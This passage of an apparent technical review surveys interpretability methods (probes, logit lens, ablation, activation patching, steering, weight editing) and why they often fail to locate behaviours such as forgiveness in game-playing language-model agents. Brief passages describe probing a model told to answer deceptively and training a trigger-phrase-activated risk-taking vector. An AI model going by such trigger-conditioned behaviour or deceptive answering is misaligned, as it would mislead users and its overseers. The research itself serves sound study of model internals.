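so a network might first compute B^D, then divide, round down and take the remainder. Probes recovered these intermediate quantities very well at the token position that holds D. They explained all of the variation in B^D and 96% of the variation in the quotient N / B^D. Anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the network follows the formula and passes the quotient on to the positions that produce the answer.

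Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from the D position with what they would have read on a different prompt. If the other prompt had a different N or B, the answer never changed. If it had a different D, the network gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. If the D position had passed on the quotient, changing N or B would also have changed the answer, so the answer positions were reading only D from it. A wider search found that N, B and D mostly travel separately until they reach the answer positions.

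The study also shows why a probe's results should be compared with results from an untrained network. Its probes recovered much of the same information from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. A similar problem could easily arise with collective welfare, because the joint payoff is a simple function of a few numbers in the prompt. A probe might recover it from an agent that never adds up payoffs. If the probe does about as well on an untrained copy of the network, its success is not evidence that the agent learned to care about the total.

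Information can also be readable at one depth and have its effect at another. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined dialogues about planning research in which a model had to infer its partner's expertise. Expertise was most readable in the early layers, and probe performance fell to near chance before the middle of the network. Patching in the difference between expert and novice partners at the most readable layer barely changed a fixed reading taken near the end of the network. Patching in the same difference past the midpoint had more than ten times the effect, and the difference carried through almost completely.

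Part of this contrast is expected, because a difference inserted late passes through fewer layers before the reading. A control with matched random content placed the transition at the same depth, which makes it less likely that the result is only an artefact of distance. Still, the experiment measured an internal reading rather than the model's reply, and the evidence comes from one model and synthetic dialogues. The warning also applies to game-playing agents, which have to infer an opponent's character over several rounds in much the same way. If a probe finds an "early context layer" in such an agent, changing the information there may have very little effect.

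Lu and colleagues found a gap of about ten layers in a test of grammar. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets the first kind right and the second wrong. The researchers wrote 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, 24 of each kind, and compared the models' answers with the best results from the logit lens and from probes.

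Qwen3-0.6B Instruct correctly answered 25% of the questions about the "promised" sentences, below the 50% expected from guessing. The logit lens reached 67% and a probe 90%. The larger Qwen3-14B Instruct chose the right paraphrase for 58% of these sentences, while a probe got all of them right.

Steering the smaller model by adding the probe's direction to the residual stream had no effect on whether its answers were right, at any strength the researchers tried. Patching did work, but it worked best at layer 26, while the probe had peaked at layer 16. In the 14B model, patching worked best at layer 27 and the probe peaked at layer 17. In two base models, which had not gone through instruction tuning, patching worked best at or close to the layer where the probe peaked. Konrad and colleagues found that moral framing was readable before instruction tuning but only affected judgments afterwards,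 which also suggests that instruction tuning can change how a model uses information it already has.

The exact figures deserve some scepticism. With 24 sentences of each kind, one sentence changes a score by about four percentage points. Lu and colleagues also picked the best layer after seeing the results, which inflates the probes' scores. When they tested the probes on verbs that had not appeared in the fitting data, only the 14B model's probe remained accurate on the "promised" sentences. The smaller model's 90% probably comes largely from the probe recognising particular verbs, so the 14B model provides better evidence of a gap between what a probe can read from a layer and what the model does.

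### Used but hard to read

A feature can also have a causal role without being readable by a probe, as Huang and Chang (2025) show with a counterexample in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. Researchers therefore can't rule out a layer just because probes fail there, although *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* states that a feature must be readable to have a causal role.

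Researchers studied a vision transformer with 12 layers that counts squares and rectangles in simple images. Such a network holds one vector for each patch of the image and one extra vector, the CLS token, from which it makes its prediction. The researchers took two images that shared an object, one with a second object and one without. They copied the shared object's vector from the two-object image to the same place in the one-object image. That spot looked the same in both images, but in the middle layers the copied vector was enough to change the network's count from 1 to 2. Probes could recover the total only weakly from those vectors.

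The pattern reversed in the last layers. Probes recovered the count from the objects' vectors with over 90% accuracy, but patching those vectors had no effect. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle of the network, but patching the token changed the prediction only in the final layers.

The architecture explains part of this. After the last attention step, the objects' vectors can no longer affect the prediction. Likewise, in a language model, a probe on the last layer's output vector at the word that describes the opponent's defection could be perfectly accurate, even though that vector can no longer affect the agent's next token.

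The middle-layer result is harder to interpret because patching copies a whole vector, which may carry a partial signal rather than the total. In an image with three objects, for example, patching the rectangle changed the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The result held across 20 pairs of images, all in one small network. That is enough to refute the general rule, but it gives little idea of how often the exception occurs in language models.

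### Directions within a layer

Even at the right layer, a probe may rely on the wrong signals, because a layer contains many. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for true statements at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, in prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. The probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly.

To see what the probe relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. If feature i has direction d(i) and activity f(i), the probe's score is approximately

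w · h ≈ Σ f(i) × (w · d(i))

The researchers ranked 16,384 features twice, once by their alignment with the probe (the size of w · d(i)) and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in each feature. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both lists.

They then removed different groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed about 1%. The size of the disturbance doesn't explain this, because removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe had a smaller effect than removing the 16 that ranked high on both lists, even though they made up 13.9% of the activation's size, against 5.7%.

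However, the paper's title is stronger than its results. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model does use something the probe found. The mistake was to rank features by alignment alone, ignoring f(i). A feature can point the same way as the probe and still contribute nothing if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, removing 16 features changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction.

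The best direction for reading a property (probing) may be a poor one for changing behaviour (steering). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. Steering with the directions that most favoured probing had almost no effect. In Gemma, the difference between the average activations of the two classes worked for steering but hardly at all for probing, where it scored about 0.6 (chance is 0.5).

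### What readings are good for

Few researchers treat a probe's result as conclusive. They use readings to decide where to intervene. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment* uses probes to pick out candidates and steering to test whether they affect behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) likewise argues that a reading combined with steering is a stricter test than either alone. Curth and colleagues paired the logit lens with patching.

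A good argument for this approach is that it takes less computation. Gemma2-2b-it has 234 attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Testing each one separately on 100 prompts takes 23,400 runs of the model, whereas 100 runs provide the recordings for any number of probes and attributions. The difference is even greater for individual neurons. Tiwari and colleagues show that readings can narrow a search from thousands of features to 16 effective ones, if they account for how active each feature is.

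The argument for probing first is much weaker for whole layers. Patching all 26 layers on 100 pairs of prompts takes only 2,600 patched runs, which is practical for a model of this size, and a preliminary probe could easily point to the wrong layers. Anyone who had patched Qwen3-0.6B Instruct only at the probe's peak would have been ten layers away from the most effective one. In the counting network, a search limited to the most readable object vectors would have led to the final layers, where patching those vectors had no effect. For a claim about a "forgiveness layer", it is therefore better to intervene on every layer first, then use readings to choose among the heads and neurons inside the layers that affect the behaviour.

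## How ablation, patching and steering test a layer

In an intervention, researchers change part of a network while it runs and measure the effect on its output. A full description includes which activation they changed, at which token position, what they replaced it with and how they scored the result. Ablation, patching and steering differ mainly in the replacement value.

| Method | New value of the activation | Question it can help to answer |
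|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zero, an average, or the value from a randomly chosen prompt | Does the agent need this component? |
| Patching | The value from a second run that differs in one known respect | Does this component carry the difference between the runs? |
| Steering | The old value plus a chosen vector | Can a push in this direction change the move? |
| Clamping | A fixed value, whatever the rest of the network does | What remains of an effect if this part cannot respond? |

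### Ablation and the choice of a replacement

When ablation removes a component, later layers still need a vector in place of its output. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) took this average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, chosen at random.

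Zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree even about a simple component. Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the gap between the logits for cooperating and defecting, whatever has happened in the game. Zero ablation lowers the gap by 1.5, so the head looks important. Mean ablation changes nothing, because the head's average contribution is also 1.5. Both results are correct, because the head makes the agent more cooperative but plays no part in the agent's response to a defection.

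Mean and resample ablation can also give different results. For example, a head might output +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later block might be active whenever the absolute value of that output is 1. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, a value the head never produces, and so switches the later block off. Resample ablation replaces it with either +1 or −1, so the block stays active.

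Zero is an arbitrary value inside a network, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main zero-ablation experiments with averages instead. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that zero ablation gave one attention head values it never takes on real inputs, so the researchers also replaced the head's output with its output on a different galaxy. This changed the model's prediction by about 0.001 or less, although its predictions for the two galaxies typically differed by 0.035. To check their code, the researchers also patched in each galaxy's own activations and confirmed that the predictions stayed the same.

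A standard test case shows how much the choice of replacement value matters. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, must complete sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the bag to" with the name that appears only once. Some of its heads are backups, which take over when the heads that normally do this fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well a ranking based on removing one head at a time identifies these backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with averages. Ablation results are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state the replacement value.

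### Patching between two prompts

Patching gives more control because the researchers choose what differs between the two runs. Suppose an agent forgives a defection that the prompt calls "accidental" but retaliates if the prompt calls it "deliberate", and the prompts are otherwise identical. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs, which looks like this for the agent:

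1. Run the "accidental" prompt and save the activations. The agent cooperates, with a logit gap of, say, 2.
2. Run the "deliberate" prompt. The agent defects, with a gap of −2.
3. Run the "deliberate" prompt again, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and let everything after it recompute.

The normalised patching effect is the share of the original difference that the copied activation restores:

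effect = (d(patched) − d(defecting)) / (d(cooperating) − d(defecting))

If the third run gives a gap of 1, the effect is (1 + 2)/(2 + 2), or 75%. A negative effect means that the activation pushed the agent further towards defection. The effect can also exceed 100%, because a patched run mixes two states that never occur together.

Researchers can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the defecting run into the cooperating one, and measure how much of the gap is lost. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions provide different evidence. Copying into the defecting run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore cooperation, and copying into the cooperating run tests whether the agent needs that activation to keep cooperating.

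Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Patching a head that contributes equally to cooperation in both runs has no effect, however large that contribution is. If the prompts differ in the opponent's last move, the experiment traces how the agent keeps track of moves, not how it decides whether to forgive. If an agent cooperates equally strongly after both prompts, the denominator of the patching score is zero and there is no difference to trace. Studying unconditional cooperators therefore requires ablation or a comparison with another agent.

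Even within one task, the heads that patching detects depend on which words are changed. GPT-2 small has three main "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name, patching detected at most one of the three with any of their scoring methods. When they changed the first mention and the other name instead, patching detected all three in almost every version of the experiment.

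Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of replacing the words. Noise can produce a peak at a particular layer that replacing the words does not. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it nearly disappeared when they replaced the words. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. Noise seems to disrupt the network's normal workings as well as removing the relevant information. In GPT-2 small, the name movers normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name, but with noise they put 26% on one of the two names and 21% on the other. In games, researchers can easily avoid noise by swapping one move for another.

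Both papers recommend scoring with the logit gap. Probabilities can hide components that push against an answer, since a probability already close to zero can hardly fall further. But when an agent defects, a patch that simply breaks the network can improve the logit-gap score, because it may bring both logits close together. In the example above, that moves the gap from −2 to 0 and counts as restoring 50% of the agent's cooperation. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

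Patching several neighbouring layers at once tends to make weak peaks look stronger. Zhang and Nanda found that windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Such a result should be attributed to the whole window rather than to its middle layer.

### When either component is enough, and when both are required

Heimersheim and Nanda use a thought experiment to show how much patching results can differ between the two directions. In a version adapted to an agent, two heads, A and B, are both active in the cooperating run and inactive in the defecting run. The logit gap is 2 if the agent cooperates and −2 if it defects.

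| | Remove A from the cooperating run | Copy A into the defecting run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Gap stays at 2: no effect | Gap rises to 2: 100% restored |
| Both heads are required | Gap falls to −2: 100% lost | Gap stays at −2: no effect |

Suppose two heads, A and B, can contribute to a behaviour. If either head is enough to produce it, removing A has no effect because B is still active, but copying A into the defecting run fully restores the behaviour. If both heads are required, removing A eliminates the behaviour, and copying A alone has no effect. Testing one head at a time, a researcher who only removes heads will miss both in the first case, and one who only copies them will miss both in the second.

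Real agents may well contain both arrangements, in which case the two tests rank the layers differently. Suppose heads in layers 5 and 9 are interchangeable, so that the gap rises by 2 whether one or both are active. Heads in layers 14 and 20 add another 2, but only if both are active. The gap is again 2 with everything active and −2 with everything inactive.

| Head | Share lost when removed | Share restored when copied in |
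|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 0% | 50% |
| Layer 9 | 0% | 50% |
| Layer 14 | 50% | 0% |
| Layer 20 | 50% | 0% |

Two researchers could both measure correctly and still attribute cooperation to different layers. One looking for what the agent needs would name layers 14 and 20 and describe cooperation as a fairly late process, while one looking for what is sufficient would name layers 5 and 9 and describe it as an early process.

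The example assumes that none of the heads takes input from another. If the head in layer 20 got its signal from layer 14, its output in the cooperating run would already include that signal, and copying that output alone would be enough. Sufficiency tests therefore tend to pick out components at the end of a chain.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the difference between the two measurements is always an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. In the first table, this term is −4 logits when either head is enough and +4 when both are required. They also measured how well the two rankings of attention heads agree in real models. The correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task in which one word changes from singular to plural, and 0.92 for the name task when the prompts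 swapped the two names. With prompts that differed more, it fell as low as 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for a number-comparison task in GPT-2 XL. These results strongly favour changing a single word in an agent's prompt over rewriting the whole history of the game.

Patching and zero ablation can disagree even in a network whose parts add up. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs such a case. Suppose the gap is the sum of two layers' contributions, and each layer contributes 1 in the cooperating run and −0.5 in the defecting run, so the gaps are 2 and −1. Copying one layer's output from the cooperating run into the defecting run raises the gap by 1.5, to 0.5, and the agent cooperates. Setting that output to zero instead raises the gap by only 0.5, to −0.5, and the agent still defects. Zeroing one layer in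 the cooperating run leaves a gap of 1, so the agent still cooperates. Patching measures the contrast between two runs, while zero ablation measures how far a component's output is from zero in one run, so neither result limits the other.

Later layers can also compensate for a removed component, so an ablation that doesn't change the agent's behaviour is weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

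### Early and late layers that appear in almost every sweep

Researchers usually patch one layer after another and, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, plot the output against the patched layer. The simplest version copies the whole residual stream at one token position. This method fixes part of the result before the experiment begins.

Before the first layer, the stream at each position holds only the vector for that token. Replacing the vector for "deliberate" with the one for "accidental" gives the network exactly the input it would have received from the other prompt, so the patch must transfer 100% of the difference. After the last layer, the model computes its next token from the answer position alone, so replacing the stream there also transfers exactly 100%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this for the answer position and for replacing every position at any one layer.

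The results at the opposite corners are fixed too. Before the first layer, the answer position holds the same token in both prompts, so replacing it does nothing. Replacing the activation at the word "deliberate" after the last layer also does nothing, because that position can no longer influence the answer.

| Stream replaced at | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| The words that differ | 100% | 0% |
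| The answer position | 0% | 100% |

These four values hold for any transformer and any behaviour, as long as the prompts differ somewhere before the answer position. A sweep will therefore always find early "context" layers and late "decision" layers, whether the agent is forgiving a defection, maximising collective welfare or naming the capital of France. Finding this pattern in a sweep mostly shows how transformers work in general, not how the agent produces a particular behaviour.

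Published sweeps follow the pattern closely. In *Look Before You Leap* (2023), patching Pythia-2.8b on a question-answering task had no effect before layer 13. After layer 27, it produced the other prompt's answer with a probability above 80%, which the paper compares to hard-coding the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions that forbid a word. Where the model obeyed, the researchers replaced the stream at the last position with the one from a run without the instruction. Up to layer 17, the probability of the forbidden word changed by less than 0.01. It then rose by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. The paper takes this as direct causal evidence that layers 20 to 27 carry the difference between obeying and disobeying. They do, but some late layers had to carry it because the model computes its next word from the final stream at that position.

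A sweep can reveal the depth at which information moves from one part of the prompt to another. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swapped the names in a prompt and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct description returned when the original activations were copied back. Copying them at the names restored 93% at layer 12, 56% at layer 16, 17% at layer 20 and nothing at layer 24. Copying them at certain marker words restored less than 5% before layer 13 but passed 50% at layer 16. Information about the names therefore reached the markers in roughly layers 13 to 16, which is a finding about the model, unlike the values at the two ends of the sweep.

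Carefully chosen prompts can also show what information a layer holds. *Look Before You Leap* used prompts that differed in both the text and the question. When patched at some middle layers, the model answered the first prompt's question using the second prompt's text, so the last position at those layers must have held the question but not yet the answer. A similar test for an agent could use two prompts that differ in both the payoffs and the opponent's last move, chosen so that each combination of payoffs and move leads to a different response.

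### Testing what each layer adds

Replacing the residual stream after layer 20 tests layers 0 to 20 together. Researchers can test layer 20 alone by copying only what its attention heads and feed-forward block add to the residual stream.

A made-up agent with 26 layers shows the difference. The gap is again −2 after "deliberate" and 2 after "accidental". A head in layer 10 carries the word's meaning to the answer position, and directly accounts for 1 of the 4 logits between the two runs. The feed-forward block in layer 14 responds to this signal and accounts for the other 3. No other component contributes to the difference. Copying the residual stream from the cooperating run into the defecting run gives

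| Stream replaced at | Before layer 0 | Before layer 10 | After layer 10 | After layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word that differs | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The answer position | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Layers 0 and 25 both score 100%, although neither contributes to the behaviour. Layer 14 accounts for most of the difference, but its effect does not appear in the scores because the answer position already scores 100% after layer 10.

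Copying the components' separate outputs gives 100% for the head in layer 10, 75% for the feed-forward block in layer 14 and 0% for everything else. The head scores 100% because the block in layer 14 recomputes after the patch and adds its 3 logits. The two scores add up to 175% because each includes the 3 logits from the route through both components.

Path patching removes the double counting by letting a patched output reach only one chosen destination, while every other component receives the old value. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), for example, sends the changed outputs of earlier heads only to the queries, keys or values of a later head. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies. In the made-up agent, the path from the head straight to the output would score 25% and the path through layer 14 would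 score 75%. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream, then patching individual components and finally paths.

Real models show similar contrasts. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, a 2024 study of how models choose between a prompt and their own knowledge, patching the residual stream could show only the latest layer at which the intervention still worked. It missed the contribution of attention in layer 24, which other experiments had identified. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, replacing a single layer's attention output never changed the forbidden word's probability by more than 0.10, compared with 0.38 for the residual stream, so no single layer's attention at that position was responsible for the late effect.

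Separate outputs can have the same problem. Zhang and Nanda point out that the first feed-forward block in GPT-2 has a large effect on almost any task, so an early peak can remain after this change of method. A late block that only amplifies a choice made earlier will also score above zero. For both reasons, it is worth comparing a layer's effect on forgiveness with its effect on other behaviours.

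There is also no guarantee that a score will hold when another component changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time visits too few combinations of states to check this. They propose measuring a component's effect twice, once with an earlier component in its normal state and once with that component altered. In both cases they clamp the later component, first to its normal output and then to the replacement:

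change in B's effect = [d(A′, B′) − d(A′, B)] − [d(A, B′) − d(A, B)]

A and B are the normal outputs of the earlier and later components, and A′ and B′ are their replacements. Patching B alone gives only the second bracket. When Kadu and colleagues tested two connected heads on GPT-2 small's name task, altering the earlier head changed the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. This is reassuring for that pair, though they call the result exploratory. A claimed link between a "context" head and a "decision" head is worth checking in the same way, since the test takes only four measurements per prompt.

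### Steering, clamping and patching a single direction

Researchers often want to change one property, such as the agent's opinion of its opponent, and leave the rest of an activation alone. They do this by moving the activation h along a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + c × v

The methods differ in how they set c:

- In steering, c is a number chosen in advance.
- In clamping, c = t − v · h, which sets the activation's value along v to a target t. A target of 0 removes the direction.
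- In subspace patching, c = v · h(source) − v · h, which copies the value along v from another run.

For steering, v is often the average activation in cooperating runs minus the average in defecting runs. Researchers can add v at the answer position or at every position, and they score the result by the change in the logit gap.

A large c can put the agent in a state that it never reaches by itself, as when v · h ranges from −1 to 1 on real prompts and c is 8. If the agent cooperates in that state, this shows that later layers can convert the vector into cooperation, but not that this is why the agent normally cooperates. Clamping v · h to a t between −1 and 1 at least keeps it within its usual range.

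Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that subspace patching can also mislead, though it looks safer because c comes from a real run. Their simplest example is a network that outputs its own input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 times the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

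If we now run the network on 1 and patch in a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network gives the same output for an input of 5, but here the patch produced it using two units that normally contribute nothing. The first unit differed between the runs, and the patch turned that difference into activity in the second unit, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

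Researchers used a method called distributed alignment search to train a direction in the feed-forward neurons of layer 8 of GPT-2 small, aiming to change which name the model preferred. Patching along this direction reduced the gap between the correct and incorrect names by 46.7%, while patching all the neurons in that block increased it by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They concluded that the direction worked largely by activating a dormant pathway, and called this an interpretability illusion.

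Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They applied the same test to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides agree carries the signal. Part of that unit's direction also has no influence on the output, and removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so a correct explanation fails the test. They also interpret the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, rather than a misleading success, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases.

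The objection to the test is convincing, and Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the roles of the toy network's directions depend on the choice of coordinates. The low success rate is a weaker argument, because several components usually contribute to the same behaviour, and one that closes half the gap can matter without changing the answer by itself. Neither argument explains why one direction within a block should have so much more effect than the whole block.

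Tanyel and Ayvaz offer an explanation for why patching one part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching the whole. If researchers divide an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, which in the GPT-2 case would have to be about −55%. Training a direction to produce the largest possible effect favours parts that exceed the whole in this way.

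They tested this in six small models, at 18,221 combinations of layer and position. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of them. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. Even if a layer contains two real signals that cancel out, and the trained direction isolates one of them, the output receives only the net effect, so the layer isn't what normally moves the answer.

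This evidence supports the practical warning in Makelov and colleagues' paper, whether or not "illusion" is the right word. At 4,300 of the sites, the trained direction had an effect even though patching the whole activation, alone or together with one other part of the same layer, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the total difference between the prompts. But someone who trained a separate "forgiveness direction" at every layer of an agent could still get positive results at almost every layer. Patching the whole activation at the same site takes only a few extra runs and shows how much of the effect the network itself produces there.

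## Why changing a behaviour at a layer does not show that it is located there

Suppose researchers adjust only the weights of layer 20 and find that a retaliating agent now forgives. This does not show that forgiveness is located in layer 20, because a similar adjustment to layer 12, or to an attention head picked at random, might have worked too. When researchers have checked such alternatives, many have worked.

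### Editing a fact where tracing does not find it

The best-known check of this kind, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), concerned facts rather than moral behaviour. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, could output correctly, and compared where a form of patching located each fact with where an edit to the weights could change it.

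The patching method is called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92%, but adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The researchers then restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward blocks at one token and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The main editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one feed-forward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. With p for the probability of that answer, the score is

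rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Facts that tracing placed at layer 6 were no easier to rewrite at that layer. The correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score there was −0.13, whereas it should be positive if an edit works best where the model stores the fact. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, the tracing result explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

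ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at the other layers tested, apart from the last. Most of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects the failure at the last layer, and the other scores vary too little for tracing to predict much. Even so, an edit that works at nearly every layer can't single one out as the location of a fact. The result also held for other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. Locating facts by zeroing activations instead of adding noise led to the same conclusion, so the noise doesn't explain the result.

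Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. The link between tracing and editing success barely changed when they erased a fact, strengthened it, or made the model give the answer it had given under noise. It grew stronger only in "fact forcing", in which they left the noise on the subject and edited the model to give the correct answer anyway. When they did this by fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. The relationship was statistically significant but of little practical use, because always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

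Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Tracing measures where information travels during a run, while editing measures where a change can override that information. In a game-playing agent, information about a defection might reach the answer through an attention head in layer 10, while an edit to layer 18 could make the agent cooperate regardless.

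### Edits at random locations

A fairer test of a location would compare the best possible edit there with the best possible edit elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this comparison for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They started from an existing method that uses probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then steers each head with the usual difference between its average activations on true and false answers.

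The evidence for those 16 heads initially looked strong. Steering them made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative, whereas steering random sets of 16 heads often had no noticeable effect (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference).

This comparison is biased because the probes and the steering vectors come from the same activations. If a head's activations separate true and false answers poorly, its steering vector will be mostly noise, and steering there will fail even if a better vector exists. Wang and Veitch therefore trained an edit for each set of heads, allowing changes only at those heads. They used pairs of true and false answers and an objective that raises the probability of the true one.

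Trained edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer, but trained edits at randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. In a further test of 24 single heads chosen at random, edits at five of them matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had a high probe accuracy.

A successful edit is then weak evidence that the behaviour is located at the edited head. If the same share of all 1,024 heads would work, there are about 213 of them. Even if truthfulness were located at exactly one of these, a successful edit would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of having found it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* points out that a successful edit does show that an edit at that place can change the behaviour, but that this is true by definition.

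A fair comparison of an agent's layers requires the same tuning effort at each one. If researchers spend a week tuning a forgiveness vector for layer 20 but try only one quick vector at each of the other layers, layer 20 will probably show the largest effect.

Editing random locations can work better than editing the ones that causal tracing picks. In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of toxic text in GPT-2 XL, an old model with 48 layers. They used about 1,300 prompts that seem harmless but lead the model to write toxic text. Causal tracing pointed to the feed-forward blocks of the first six layers. They then edited different sets of blocks to make the model reply with a stock refusal.

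| Feed-forward blocks edited | Toxic completions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78 |
| Several, chosen by tracing | 53.4% | 106 |
| Several, at random from the first 15 layers | 37.4% | 133 |
| Several, at random from all layers | 28.6% | 106 |

Random edits across the whole network removed far more toxicity than the edits guided by tracing. Both increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by almost the same amount.

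However, some of this success may come from damage to the model. Das and colleagues saw degenerate text after random edits, and an automated judge rated the text as more coherent after edits guided by tracing. Nonsense is seldom toxic, so an edit that damages the model can lower measured toxicity. Likewise, an edit that merely makes a retaliating agent choose at random will make it seem more forgiving.

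### Training one layer at a time

Fine-tuning a single layer gives a similar result. In one experiment, researchers trained copies of Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, on 288 multiple-choice questions, each with a safe and a risky option. One question offered a choice between a meme certain to get 100 likes and another that would get either 1,000 or none. Some copies learned to take the risk and others to avoid it.

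Models trained with low-rank adapters on all layers made the trained choice on about 97% of the held-out questions. An adapter on any single layer from roughly 18 to 28 did about as well. Only about 58 questions were held out, too few to detect small differences between layers, and the single-layer versions carried over slightly less well to questions about the model's own attitude to risk. Still, an adapter on any one of about 11 layers was almost enough by itself to train the behaviour.

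The adapter on layer 22 added nearly the same vector to the feed-forward block's output whatever the text was. The researchers then trained a single vector to replace the adapter, and it worked even better. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction, and 0 perpendicular), so even within one layer, there was more than one way to produce the behaviour.

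This makes the question "where did training put the behaviour?" hard to interpret. In the copy with an adapter on layer 22, the adapter is necessary, because without it the model is the original Gemma, and sufficient, because adding it to the original produces the trained choices. An analyst could establish both facts and correctly name layer 22, but the same analysis of another copy would name layer 25. Both answers reflect where the experimenters allowed the weights to change, and we learn little from them about risk-taking.

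If every layer has an adapter, the training algorithm divides the change among the layers. How it does so may well depend on details such as the learning rate and the adapters' random starting values. Replacing a tuned model's activations with its base model's can show which layers matter in the finished agent, but not that training had to use those layers.

A further experiment distinguishes where training changed a network from where the network computes the behaviour. Researchers trained a vector to make Gemma take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. They added the vector just before the answer whether or not the trigger was present, so the vector alone could not explain the difference in behaviour. The unchanged attention heads apparently produced the difference, because the trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the original model's attention queries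 in all the layers where this could have an effect.

These results are preliminary, but they are relevant to forgiveness, which also depends on something in the prompt. A vector at layer 20 could make an agent cooperate after accidental defections but not after deliberate ones, even though the attention heads that detect the word "accidental" are in layers that training did not change.

### Vectors that last for many layers

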